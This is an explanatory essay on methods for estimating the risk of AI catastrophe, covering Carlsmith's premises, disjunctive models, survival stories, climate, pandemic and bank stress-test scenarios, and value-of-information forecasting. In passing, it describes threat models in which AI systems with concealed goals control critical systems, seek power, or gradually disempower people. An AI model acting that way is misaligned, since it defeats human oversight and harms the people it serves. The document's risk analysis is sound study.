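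In a small survey, splitting the question into conditional steps lowered the estimated risk by a fifth to a quarter. For *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Alex Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for probabilities on steps adapted from Carlsmith's, and separately for the overall risk if somebody builds artificial general intelligence. The average overall answer was 23.2%, while the average answers for the steps multiplied to 18.7%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The same people answered both versions and may have tried to be consistent, so the difference could be larger if separate groups answered each version.

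An effect of that size would not explain most of the gap between Carlsmith and Soares, who put the three-premise total at 77%. Soares's quick figures for all six premises multiplied to 69%, and he took the drop from 77% as a sign that he had fallen for the fallacy himself. Most of the gap comes from disagreements about AI. For example, Soares thinks few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so if the fourth premise holds, the fifth almost certainly does too. Carlsmith was sympathetic and considered raising his 40% estimate for the fifth.

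They also disagreed about the response to a near-disaster. Soares expected governments to waste any warning, as he thought they had with COVID-19. Carlsmith pointed to the reaction against nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and thought an AI attack that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares agreed that such an attack might have that effect, but considered it too narrow a possibility to count on.

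The same argument continues over newer estimates. The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog gave a 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligent agents, then estimated each safeguard's chance of failing if the earlier ones had failed: 30% for ordinary training, 30% for better alignment methods, 40% for shutting AI down after a near miss and 80% for humanity's ability to withstand an attack. Multiplying all five numbers gives 2.6%. Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, objected that calling each step conditional doesn't ensure that the numbers fully account for the earlier failures. If ordinary training fails, for instance, alignment is probably harder than optimists believed, so better methods are more likely to fail too. Raising that figure from 30% to 60% would double the total.

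Harms also showed that carelessly splitting a risk into stages can exaggerate it. If an analyst gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% sounds modest, they will conclude that there is a 63% chance of extinction over the century.

### When any one failure is enough

Carlsmith's model is conjunctive: catastrophe requires every condition to hold. Catastrophe therefore cannot be more likely than the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so catastrophe is at least as likely as the most likely one. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith with Soares on this point and adds that both structures are simplifications. For example, a disaster might happen if A and B are both true, or if C alone is true.

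Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He thinks humanity will avoid ruin only if people solve the technical problem of alignment, the organisation that builds the AI manages it safely, and somebody has a workable plan for using it to prevent later disasters. He accepts that these requirements are correlated, because a society competent enough to meet one would be more likely to meet the others, but he doubts that humanity is that competent.

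If catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, any one of them going right is enough to prevent it. Carlsmith restated his argument this way and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, but Soares pointed out that this is the same calculation in different words and so cannot correct its bias. He thought Carlsmith should also try to list the conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive. For illustration, he supposed that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), an easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research community (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that humanity would have some chance even if one of these conditions were missing, for example if a mediocre research community faced an easy problem.

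This objection mirrors Soares's own, since each man can say that the other's list includes unnecessary conditions, which lower the probability of whatever outcome the list describes. Ignoring correlation between conditions has the same effect. If the three events in the example about bad handling were required for survival instead of catastrophe, treating them as independent would put the chance of survival at 6.4% instead of 17.2%. An analyst who writes both lists can at least see how much the estimate depends on whether the list describes survival or catastrophe.

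### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin from the conditions that would save humanity. They identify four:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans research into such systems.
- Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Some systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

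These philosophers use a time frame of a few thousand years, so a barrier that only delayed AI for a century would not count. They also treat near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive, but not AI control of politics that leaves people free in their private lives.

Any of the four is enough for survival, so the probability of destruction is the chance that all of them fail. Like Carlsmith, they judge each one assuming that the earlier ones have failed. They explain why by comparing humanity to a castaway who could be rescued by either of two boat companies. After estimating the chance of rescue by the first company, the castaway needs to estimate the chance that the second would send a boat if the first did not.

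Cappelen and colleagues argue that their approach requires optimists to explain which story they expect and why. A ban, for example, would need every country to give up the benefits of advanced AI and keep to the agreement for millennia. They conclude that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in these stories to rule out a significant risk.

That conclusion depends on the level of risk that counts as significant. If each of the four safeguards has a 50% chance of failing after the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6.25%. If each has a 32% chance, the risk is only about 1%, and 68% confidence in a safeguard doesn't sound unreasonable. It is less clear that anyone should still be 68% confident in the last safeguard after the first three have failed. The paper argues that each safeguard faces its own difficulty, but a race between countries could both prevent a ban and leave too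 little time for alignment and oversight.

Although this method focuses on survival, it still multiplies the probabilities of four failures to get the probability of destruction, so the multiple-stage objection applies to it too. Its main advantage is that each survival story suggests different work. Someone who places most hope in a ban should prepare to use AI accidents to win support for one, while someone who relies on oversight should try to prevent those accidents and improve monitoring.

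### How uncertainty passes through the product

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities for his premises. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* puts these probabilities into Analytica, software for building probability models that readers can adjust. The median reviewer's answers imply a 9.15% chance of catastrophe. The model also fits a distribution to the reviewers' disagreement, in which about 10% of experts would put the chance above 17% and about 5% above 27%. The distribution describes the spread of opinion among the reviewers, excluding a few who were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing the problem.

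The average answers in Bates's survey multiplied to 18.7%, but his best estimate of the risk was 1.6%, and he thought it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%. He argued that averages mislead when the uncertainty about each step spans orders of magnitude. Every step must happen for the catastrophe to occur, so one very unlikely step makes it very unlikely, however likely the others are.

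Suppose a catastrophe takes three steps, and the analyst thinks each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with even odds and no connection between the steps. There are eight equally likely combinations. Imagine 8,000 worlds, with 1,000 for each combination:

| Steps with a 90% probability | Worlds | Risk in each world | Expected catastrophes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1,000 | 72.9% | 729 |
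| 2 | 3,000 | 8.1% | 243 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.9% | 27 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

In half of these worlds, the risk is below 1%, which is Bates's point. But catastrophe happens in 1,000 of the 8,000, or 12.5%, which is also the product of the three average probabilities, 50% × 50% × 50%. An analyst who doesn't know which world is real should put the probability of catastrophe at 12.5%, by the same law of total probability that produces any headline figure.

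The average is also the right figure for deciding whether a precaution is worth its cost, if the aim is to minimise expected losses. Suppose a safeguard would eliminate the risk but cost 5% as much as the catastrophe. Buying it in all 8,000 worlds would cost as much as 400 catastrophes and prevent 1,000. An analyst who used a more typical value, such as the geometric mean of 2.7%, would expect it to prevent only 216 and wrongly reject it.

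For a decision like this, 18.7% is therefore a better summary of Bates's survey than 1.6%. It equals the average risk if every respondent's answer is equally likely to be right and answers to different steps are unrelated. If pessimistic answers to different steps tend to be right together or wrong together, the average risk is higher. In the three-step example, it rises from 12.5% to 36.5% if the probabilities are either all 10% or all 90%.

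Bates's recommendation to find out which kind of world we live in, particularly whether alignment will be easy, is better supported. If a test could identify the 1,000 most dangerous worlds, buying the safeguard only in those worlds would prevent 729 catastrophes at a cost equal to that of 50.

He also acknowledges that his result requires catastrophe to depend on a single chain of steps. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) treats the soundness of an argument as one more condition on its estimate. This matters most for low estimates. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Bates's chain is the wrong model, and that the risk is 1.6% if it is right and 20% if it is wrong. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 1.6% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 3.4%, and most of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

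### Catastrophe without a disaster

Carlsmith's chain leaves out a gradual loss of control that never causes a trillion dollars of damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates existential outcomes that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe from permanent disempowerment that needs no acute disaster. In the first case, a harmful process spreads, and attempts to stop it fail, as do attempts to preserve or rebuild what matters. In the second, people hand important decisions to AI systems until they can no longer realistically take those decisions back, though they may remain alive and prosperous.

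Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate the probability of either route, so the figures here are invented. If a civilisation-scale catastrophe has a 10% chance and leads to an existential outcome 30% of the time, the first route adds 3 percentage points to the total risk. If the risk without such a catastrophe is 2%, the second route adds 0.9 × 2% = 1.8 points. Food stocks and plans for rebuilding could reduce the risk from the first route but not from the second.

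The second route is also harder to draw as an event tree, because it may have no initiating event. People who hand decisions to AI may still be able to replace the systems or change the rules, so handing over decisions does not by itself make disempowerment permanent. An analyst could instead condition on whether people keep the ability to make those changes as they depend more on AI.

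## Projections tied to a scenario in climate science, epidemiology and banking

Carlsmith gave every condition in his chain a probability. Researchers in several other fields instead make scenario projections, in which they describe a possible future and calculate what would follow from it, usually without estimating how likely that future is. In the formula for a headline probability, Σ P(C|s)P(s), a scenario projection provides P(C|s) for a handful of states and leaves P(s) unspecified.

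### From emissions to temperatures

Nobody can predict the population, technology and politics of 2100, but climate scientists have good physical models of what greenhouse gases do. They therefore model emissions and their effects separately. Integrated assessment models simulate how the economy and energy system would develop under stated assumptions about population, growth, technology costs and climate policy, and produce a path for emissions and land use. Climate models use that path to calculate temperature, rainfall and other results. Full simulations take a lot of computing time, so modelling groups around the world run the same small set of scenarios. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, draws on their results.

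The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) projects that average warming in 2081–2100, compared with 1850–1900, is "very likely" to be 1.0 to 1.8°C under the lowest emissions scenario, SSP1-1.9, and 3.3 to 5.7°C under the highest, SSP5-8.5. "Very likely" means at least a 90% chance. These probabilities cover only how the climate would respond to the emissions in each scenario.

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design of seven new scenarios that will be used in the IPCC's next assessment. Full simulations are still under way, but Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the new and old scenarios through 841 versions of a simple climate model to reflect uncertainty about the climate's response.

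| Scenario | Main assumption | CO₂ emitted 2024–2100, billion tonnes | Warming in 2100, median (5–95% range) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very low | Rapid cuts, passing 1.5°C by as little as plausible | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| High | Governments roll back current policies | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| SSP5-8.5 (previous set) | Rapid growth fuelled by coal | 7,600 | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2) |

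The ranges for Medium and High overlap a lot, but most of their width comes from uncertainty about the climate, which both scenarios share. In any one version of the climate model, higher emissions should bring more warming, so the overlap doesn't mean that a rollback might be harmless. To find the effect of a condition, an analyst has to compare the two scenarios within each version of the model.

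Each projection also depends on assumptions that are easy to miss. Van Vuuren and colleagues assume in all seven scenarios that climate change does not affect the economy or population, because other researchers will calculate those effects afterwards. They acknowledge that this assumption matters most in the high scenarios, where the damage would be greatest.

### Whether scenarios need probabilities

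Van Vuuren and colleagues require every scenario to be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible, but they do not estimate how likely each one is. Other researchers have published probabilities for future emissions, but these depend on methods and personal judgments that the field does not agree on. Such probabilities are also circular, because emissions depend partly on what governments do after reading the projections. A forecast of government policy is therefore of little use to a minister who is deciding what that policy should be.

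But many users of projections can't avoid assigning probabilities to scenarios. Suppose a town can build a sea wall for $10 million to prevent a flood that would cost $100 million. The chance of that flood is 5% under a low-emissions scenario and 30% under a high-emissions one. The wall therefore prevents $5 million of expected damage under the low scenario and $30 million under the high one, so it is worth building only if the high scenario has more than a 20% chance. The town only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 20%, but its engineers will have to guess if scientists won't help.

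Many readers misjudged how likely the high-emissions scenarios were. SSP5-8.5 and its predecessor RCP8.5, published in 2011, described a worst case, but Pielke (2026) argues in *The Retreat Continues* that these two and a third high scenario served for 15 years as the reference cases in much of climate research, assessment and policy. Using a worst case as the baseline makes every policy look more effective than it is. Hausfather estimates that warming under 2025 policies is about 1.7°C lower than under SSP5-8.5, but he attributes only about 0.7°C of that difference to real progress. The rest arises because SSP5-8.5 was never very likely.

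Van Vuuren and colleagues now call emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emission trends. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) recounts that President Trump took this as an admission that the projections had been wrong. But a projection of 4.6°C if the world burns enormous amounts of coal isn't refuted when the world burns less. This reading mistakes the condition for a forecast, and the scientists made that mistake easier by refusing to give the condition a probability.

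Calling a scenario "implausible" is a judgment about likelihood, so the field has never fully avoided such judgments. It makes them coarsely, by adding and removing scenarios, and slowly, since about 15 years passed between RCP8.5's publication and its retirement. The new set of scenarios also drops the old baseline of a world with no climate policy. Users can measure stronger or weaker policies against its Medium scenario, though Van Vuuren and colleagues warn that it is not the most likely future either.

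### Crossing two uncertainties in an epidemic

Epidemiologists could check their COVID-19 projections within months, while climate scientists will wait decades to check theirs. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, asked several research teams to project weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths over the following 3 to 12 months. Ordinary forecasts of the pandemic covered only the next four weeks, because new variants and changes in behaviour made longer forecasts unreliable. To make longer projections possible, the Hub's organisers told the teams in advance which changes to assume.

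In almost every round, they picked two uncertain variables and gave each a low and a high value. For example, combining low or high vaccination with a less or more transmissible variant makes four scenarios. Readers can then compare scenarios that differ in only one variable. Between four and nine teams ran their own models on all four scenarios.

The organisers combined the results by averaging the probabilities that the models gave to each outcome. Suppose one model projects 1,000 to 2,000 admissions in a week and another projects 5,000 to 6,000. Averaging the probabilities keeps both ranges, with half the weight on each. Averaging the ends of the ranges would instead give 3,000 to 4,000, which neither model projected. From the fourth round, the organisers also discarded the highest and lowest values before averaging.

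*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 published rounds of projections with what happened. It had to separate errors that arose because a scenario did not come true from errors that arose because a model was wrong about what would follow from that scenario.

The scenarios' assumptions were fairly accurate until the virus changed. Howerton and colleagues had enough data to check 19 of the variables, and the true value fell between the low and high assumptions for 14 of them. But in 7 of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not included became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The organisers cancelled another round before publishing it because Omicron arrived so fast.

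Howerton and colleagues excluded 79 of the 400 weeks that the rounds covered, or 20%, because of these takeovers. For each remaining week, they picked the one or two scenarios closest to reality, which came to 31% of all the combinations of scenario and week. A low percentage is expected because four different scenarios can't all come true. One good match every week would have produced 25%.

To judge the models, they then looked only at the scenarios and weeks that had come close to reality:

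- The combined projection's 95% ranges contained the true number of deaths 78% of the time, and did about equally well for cases and admissions. The typical single model managed only about 40%.
- Its error score was 39% to 58% better than that of a simple model in which the current level never changed.
- It was worse than the four-week forecasts, which had the advantage of newer data.
- It identified whether numbers were rising, flat or falling 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. It caught only 24% of the increases, which are what hospitals most need to know about.

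Howerton and colleagues describe the coverage as near its target, which seems generous, since observations fell outside the 95% ranges more than 20% of the time instead of the expected 5%. Combining the models helped a great deal, but the combined projections were overconfident even when the scenario was approximately right.

Projections were sometimes wrong even when their condition was right. Before the Delta wave, the scenarios covered a range of transmissibility that included the variant's actual value, but the projections missed both the timing and the size of the wave and were the Hub's worst. Vaccine protection faded faster than expected, and people changed their behaviour during a quiet early summer. The scenarios for the first Omicron wave, informed by early data from South Africa, also covered the variant's actual properties, and those projections were unusually accurate.

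Accuracy may also be the wrong test for some uses. Two later rounds helped US officials decide to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages from September 2022. That decision depended on the difference between scenarios with and without the boosters. Howerton and colleagues did not evaluate such differences, and case counts alone can't reveal them, because the country follows only one of the two policies.

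### A recession fixed in advance

For its annual stress test, the US Federal Reserve specifies a single severe recession and calculates whether each large bank would still have enough capital to keep lending. It doesn't estimate how likely the recession is. It may not need to for a pass-or-fail test of resilience, as long as regulators agree that banks should survive a recession that severe.

The Federal Reserve's 2026 stress test covered 32 banks. According to Barchart's *Federal Reserve to release 2026 bank stress test results on June 24* (2026), unemployment in the scenario rises to 10%, home prices fall 30% and commercial property loses 39% of its value. The Federal Reserve (2026) feeds this scenario and data from each bank into its own models, which project losses, income and capital over nine quarters. The projected losses for all the banks totaled about $708 billion. HousingWire (2026)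 attributes roughly $200 billion of this to credit cards, $160 billion to business loans and $75 billion to commercial property.

The main result is a capital ratio, which compares the shareholders' money in a bank with its assets, with riskier assets counted more heavily. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported an actual ratio of 12.8% across the 32 banks at the end of 2025. In the scenario it fell to 11.2%, far above the required minimum of 4.5%. American Banker's *Banks ace stress test but no capital changes at stake* calls this fall the smallest since the Federal Reserve reformed the test in 2020.

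The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test as higher rate assumptions* (2026) attributes the small fall to higher interest rates in the scenario, not to better loans, so the fall does not necessarily mean that banks had become safer. For example, a hypothetical bank might have $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and $128 billion of capital. If it loses $60 billion on loans but earns $44 billion from its other business, it ends with $112 billion of capital, or 11.2% of risk-weighted assets. If lower interest rates cut those earnings by $20 billion, it ends at 9.2% with the same loans. Comparing this year's result with last year's therefore mixes changes in the banks with changes in the scenario.

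Another criticism is that banks prepare for the published scenario instead of for recessions in general. A bank that expects the test to project heavy losses on commercial property can switch to assets with smaller projected losses. This improves its test results, but may not make it safer in a recession that starts elsewhere. If every bank makes the same switch, they will all hold similar assets and could fail together. Keeping the scenario and models secret would make this harder, but it would also prevent outsiders from finding mistakes in them. The Federal Reserve is moving towards openness, and has frozen capital requirements until 2027 so that it can first revise its models in response to public comments.

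Varying the scenario from year to year, or testing several at once, would show whether a bank's result depends on one particular set of assumptions about how a recession unfolds.

### Official scenarios for AI

Governments have started to write scenarios for AI too. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is the UK government's shared set, which departments use to test their policies. It varies six things:

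- how capable AI becomes
- how widely companies, countries and the public share access to the best systems
- security, meaning whether AI stays under control and how well criminals and hostile states can exploit it
- how widely people and businesses use AI
- how many workers it displaces
- how far countries cooperate

For each of these, the Office defined a scale from 1 to 5. Its first set of scenarios, developed in 2023, started from five variables with two extremes each, making 32 combinations. Analysts removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five most diverse and informative. The 2026 set also has five scenarios, ranging from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI causes little disruption, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, a US–China arms race pushes safety aside, and AI systems with concealed goals control critical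 systems.

The Office excluded estimates of likelihood from the report's scope. They would be hard to add later because the scenarios are not mutually exclusive. The Office expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios or move from one to another, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. The report still includes some judgments of likelihood. One key finding is that a few companies will probably continue to dominate the most advanced AI, which implies that "Open Frontier", a scenario with many competitors at the forefront, is less likely than most of the others.

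The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a narrower set of scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). The four scenarios vary only the pace of progress, which stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The paper describes each one using nine abilities, such as language, problem solving and handling physical objects, and adds variants such as an AI that is highly capable but can't keep learning. It draws on discussions with people who wrote the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that many governments support. It assigns no probabilities and concludes that the evidence cannot rule out any of the four.

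That conclusion rests on information up to October 2025 and already looks dated. In the scenario where progress stalls, AI systems in 2030 are still doing tasks that take people hours. The Government Office for Science cites METR's finding that by February 2026 the best systems could complete software tasks that take people 12 hours, with a 50% success rate. One measure of software work can't show whether progress will stall, and a plateau could still begin later. But someone who had given the stalling scenario a 25% chance in October 2025 would have had to consider lowering it, whereas a scenario listed without a probability has no estimate to revise.

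Besides lacking probabilities, the UK scenarios differ from climate projections in how they treat harm. A climate model takes emissions as its input and calculates the warming, whereas the UK scenarios include the harm among their inputs. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both score 1 for capability, but "Slow Burn" scores 3 for access to AI and 4 for security, while "Open Frontier" scores 5 for access and 2 for security. The Office's analysts chose the access and security scores, and no model calculated one from the other, so the comparison does not show that wider access makes the world less secure, though that may well be true. AI use is also more widespread in "Open Frontier", so the comparison would not isolate the effect of access even if both stories were accurate. Covering every combination of six variables with two settings each, as the Hub did for two variables, would take 64 scenarios.

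These exercises therefore provide neither P(s) nor P(C|s), so they can't show how much a condition changes the risk of catastrophe. They can still show an official, for example, that a plan assumes continued access to American AI or would fail if progress sped up.

### Asking underwriters to price a story

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to quantify such stories. The approach is modelled on a request that a US government terrorism insurance programme sent to insurers. The request described a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023, with 100 pounds of TNT spreading radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres downwind. No such attack had happened. The insurers had to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

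Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for AI catastrophes. An agency writes a detailed story about, for example, a terrorist using AI to design a nerve agent and exposing 5,000 passengers on the New York subway. Insurance underwriters estimate the probability of the event over a given period and the losses if it happens. The agency combines their estimates with evidence from real events, publishes the updated estimate and repeats the process with another story.

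In the simplest version of their mathematics, catastrophes of a given type occur at random at an average rate λ and cause an average loss of ξ each, so the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. If underwriters thought an attack would happen once in 500 years and cost $20 billion, the expected loss would be $40 million a year. The $20 billion is a conditional estimate of the kind the Atlanta exercise produced, while the frequency is something scenario writers usually refuse to estimate.

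It is also the one for which underwriters have the least evidence. They normally set prices from records of past claims, and in the Atlanta exercise they were mainly asked to estimate losses. Their experience with rare disasters might make them better than most people at estimating an unprecedented attack, but Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to forecasts without past cases applies to their estimates too.

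Specifying the poison, the trains and the number of passengers makes losses easier to estimate, but the chance of exactly that attack is close to zero. The underwriters would have to price a wider class, such as any AI-aided chemical attack on public transport, and somebody would have to decide how wide to make it. If two stories belong to overlapping classes, adding their expected losses counts some attacks twice. Carpenter and colleagues recognise part of this problem and ask which details of a story are enough to support an estimate.

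They hope the process would restrain both exaggerated fears and complacency, since a step-by-step story shows how much would have to go right for the attacker. But the stories could instead exaggerate fears, because vivid details often make an event feel more likely. They recommend that the people who write the stories be independent of those who estimate the probabilities, which should help because nobody would then be judging the likelihood of a disaster they invented.

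The total would still leave out catastrophes that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues expect repeated rounds to reduce that gap. But each new story could raise the estimated risk even if the world had not become more dangerous, so the agency would need to report how much of any increase came from new stories and how much from new evidence.

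## Finding the conditions that would change an estimate

Anyone who tracks AI risk has to choose which of many possible events to watch. One way to compare them is by value of information, which measures how much a person should expect the answer to a question to change their estimate, allowing for how likely each answer is. This value is low for shocking events that would barely change the estimated chance of catastrophe, and it is reduced for events that would change the estimate a lot but almost certainly won't happen.

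### Measuring how informative a question is

Suppose an analyst puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%. The analyst thinks a certain event has a 25% chance of happening, and would raise the estimate to 25% if it happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't. These estimates are consistent because their weighted average equals the current estimate: 0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 5% = 10%. If the weighted average were 12%, the analyst would expect the estimate to rise on average, and should raise it now.

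McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a report from the Forecasting Research Institute, measure each change with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. For an estimate that moves from p to q, it is:

D(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

If C is the catastrophe and E is the event, the value of information is the average of the two possible changes, weighted by how likely each one is:

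VOI = P(E) × D(P(C|E), P(C)) + P(not E) × D(P(C|not E), P(C))

In the example, the divergence is 0.0923 for the rise to 25% and 0.0167 for the fall to 5%. The value of information is 0.25 × 0.0923 + 0.75 × 0.0167 = 0.0356. The analyst also expects their score on the catastrophe question to improve by this amount under the logarithmic scoring rule.

That number is hard to interpret alone, so McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the largest value any question could have. A question whose answer revealed whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p), which is 0.325 when p is 10%. The event's value is therefore 0.0356 / 0.325, or 11% of the maximum.

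| Event, for an analyst who starts at 10% | Chance | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't | Share of maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate effect, fairly likely | 25% | 25% | 5% | 11% |
| Huge effect, tiny chance | 0.1% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.5% |
| Huge effect, small chance | 2% | 90% | 8.4% | 11% |
| No effect | 15% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

An event that would raise the estimate to 90% can be less informative than one that would raise it to 25%. If the first event has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the analyst will almost certainly learn that it didn't happen, which barely changes the estimate. It would need a chance of about 2% to be as informative as the second event.

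A terrible event can also be useless as an indicator. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a forecaster who thinks there is a 15% chance that a cyberattack kills or injures at least 100 people before 2030. The forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3% and would keep it at 3% if the attack happened, so the question of whether it will happen has zero value of information.

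Kullback–Leibler divergence can match the value of information to somebody making a decision, for at least some decisions. Averaging the changes in percentage points might seem simpler, but such a change is a distance between old and new beliefs, and *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) proves that no measure of distance can match that value. Kullback–Leibler divergence also gives the same expected total whether evidence arrives all at once or in stages, while adding up distances would count an estimate that rose and then fell back as a lot of learning.

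A question can score high even if its answer wouldn't change what anyone does. If a precaution is worth buying whenever the risk exceeds 3%, it is worth buying at 5%, 10% or 25%, so there is no point in waiting to see whether the moderate event happens. If the threshold is 7%, waiting could save the cost of the precaution, which would be unnecessary at 5%.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

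McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether interviews could produce more informative questions than those already popular on forecasting websites. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters, for about an hour each. Every interviewee estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. They then named the event that would raise this estimate the most, among events at least 10% likely by a date such as 2030. Assuming this event had happened, they looked for another at a later date, and then a third.

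The result is a conditional tree, a simple Bayesian network in which each event changes the probability of later events. Interviewees learned the idea in about 10 minutes, and the Institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions. Many interviewees still proposed dramatic but unlikely events.

Question writers turned the interviewers' notes into 75 forecasting questions. One expert had described AI locking people "out of control of their own destiny" in some administrative matter. To make this checkable, they listed several ways it could happen by 2030, such as AI systems freezing the assets of 1% of a country's people for a year, or keeping 5% of its voting-age citizens out of a national election.

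To score a question, a forecaster gave the event's probability and the risk of extinction if it happened. The survey software checked that these two numbers were consistent with the forecaster's overall estimate of extinction risk. Someone whose overall estimate is 10% cannot consistently give an event a 25% chance and say that extinction would then be 50% likely, because those numbers imply an overall risk of at least 12.5%. Forecasters often made this mistake at first, which suggests that conditional estimates don't come naturally even to people who forecast regularly.

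Eight superforecasters scored the main set of questions, and eleven experts each scored a few of them. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts at 17%. The table gives each group's average score as a share of the maximum.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response doesn't noticeably reduce the danger | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
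| AI blocks many people from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that has sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens are possible and will soon be affordable | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
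| AI spending is high, alignment looks very difficult and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The superforecasters also scored ten popular questions from the websites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. The highest score, 0.28%, went to a question about whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence. Questions about AI-made films and language models playing chess scored almost nothing. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 40 studies). Among questions with later deadlines, they were eleven times as informative, but the evidence was weaker (p = .10).

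This comparison is biased towards the interview questions. Most of them had passed a screening for informativeness in which the same superforecasters took part, whereas the researchers picked the website questions mainly for popularity. The websites also let people forecast whatever interests them, including films, so their questions may not be informative about extinction. The study therefore supports deliberately looking for informative questions, but it doesn't show that a typical interview question is nine times better.

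### What the scores can support

One person can determine a score in a sample this small. A superforecaster who put the risk of extinction at 0.1% gave the lockout by AI a 0.5% chance, but would raise that estimate of extinction risk to 10% if it happened. Since 0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, half of this person's estimated risk came from that scenario. The question scored 25% of the maximum for this person and about 0.5% on average for the other seven. An unlikely event can evidently be very informative to someone whose estimate starts near zero.

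McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two questions, so the order in the table could easily change in a larger study. The screening was also hasty, as forecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. Five of the researchers' colleagues stood in for the experts and guessed which questions the experts would find informative, but their guesses matched the experts' own scores poorly. A question about AI systems making purchases on their own, which the researchers had drawn at random from the rejected half, came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

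The superforecasters' estimates were also less stable than the scores suggest. In a follow-up survey in early 2024, two of seven people roughly quadrupled their extinction estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. This lifted the group's average from about 0.25% to 0.94%. The two may have been reacting to AI news or to thinking through scenarios. The change was larger than most of the events in the table would have caused.

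That follow-up covered all 16 combinations of four high-scoring events: the deaths, the lockout, the power-seeking and the pathogens. The superforecasters would multiply their risk estimate by 10.7 if all four happened and by about 0.3 if none did. Multiplying together their increases for each separate event would raise the estimate more than 1,400-fold, putting the probability of extinction above 100%. This figure is so high partly because outliers inflated some of the separate increases, and partly because the events overlap as evidence. Someone who already knows that AI has killed a million people learns less about the risk from hearing that a system has sought power.

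Events with later deadlines were much more informative for the experts, averaging 5.9% of the maximum compared with 0.63% for those due by 2030 (p = .043). This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use indicators as a warning, because by 2070, when the experts' two best questions would have answers, it may be too late to act on them.

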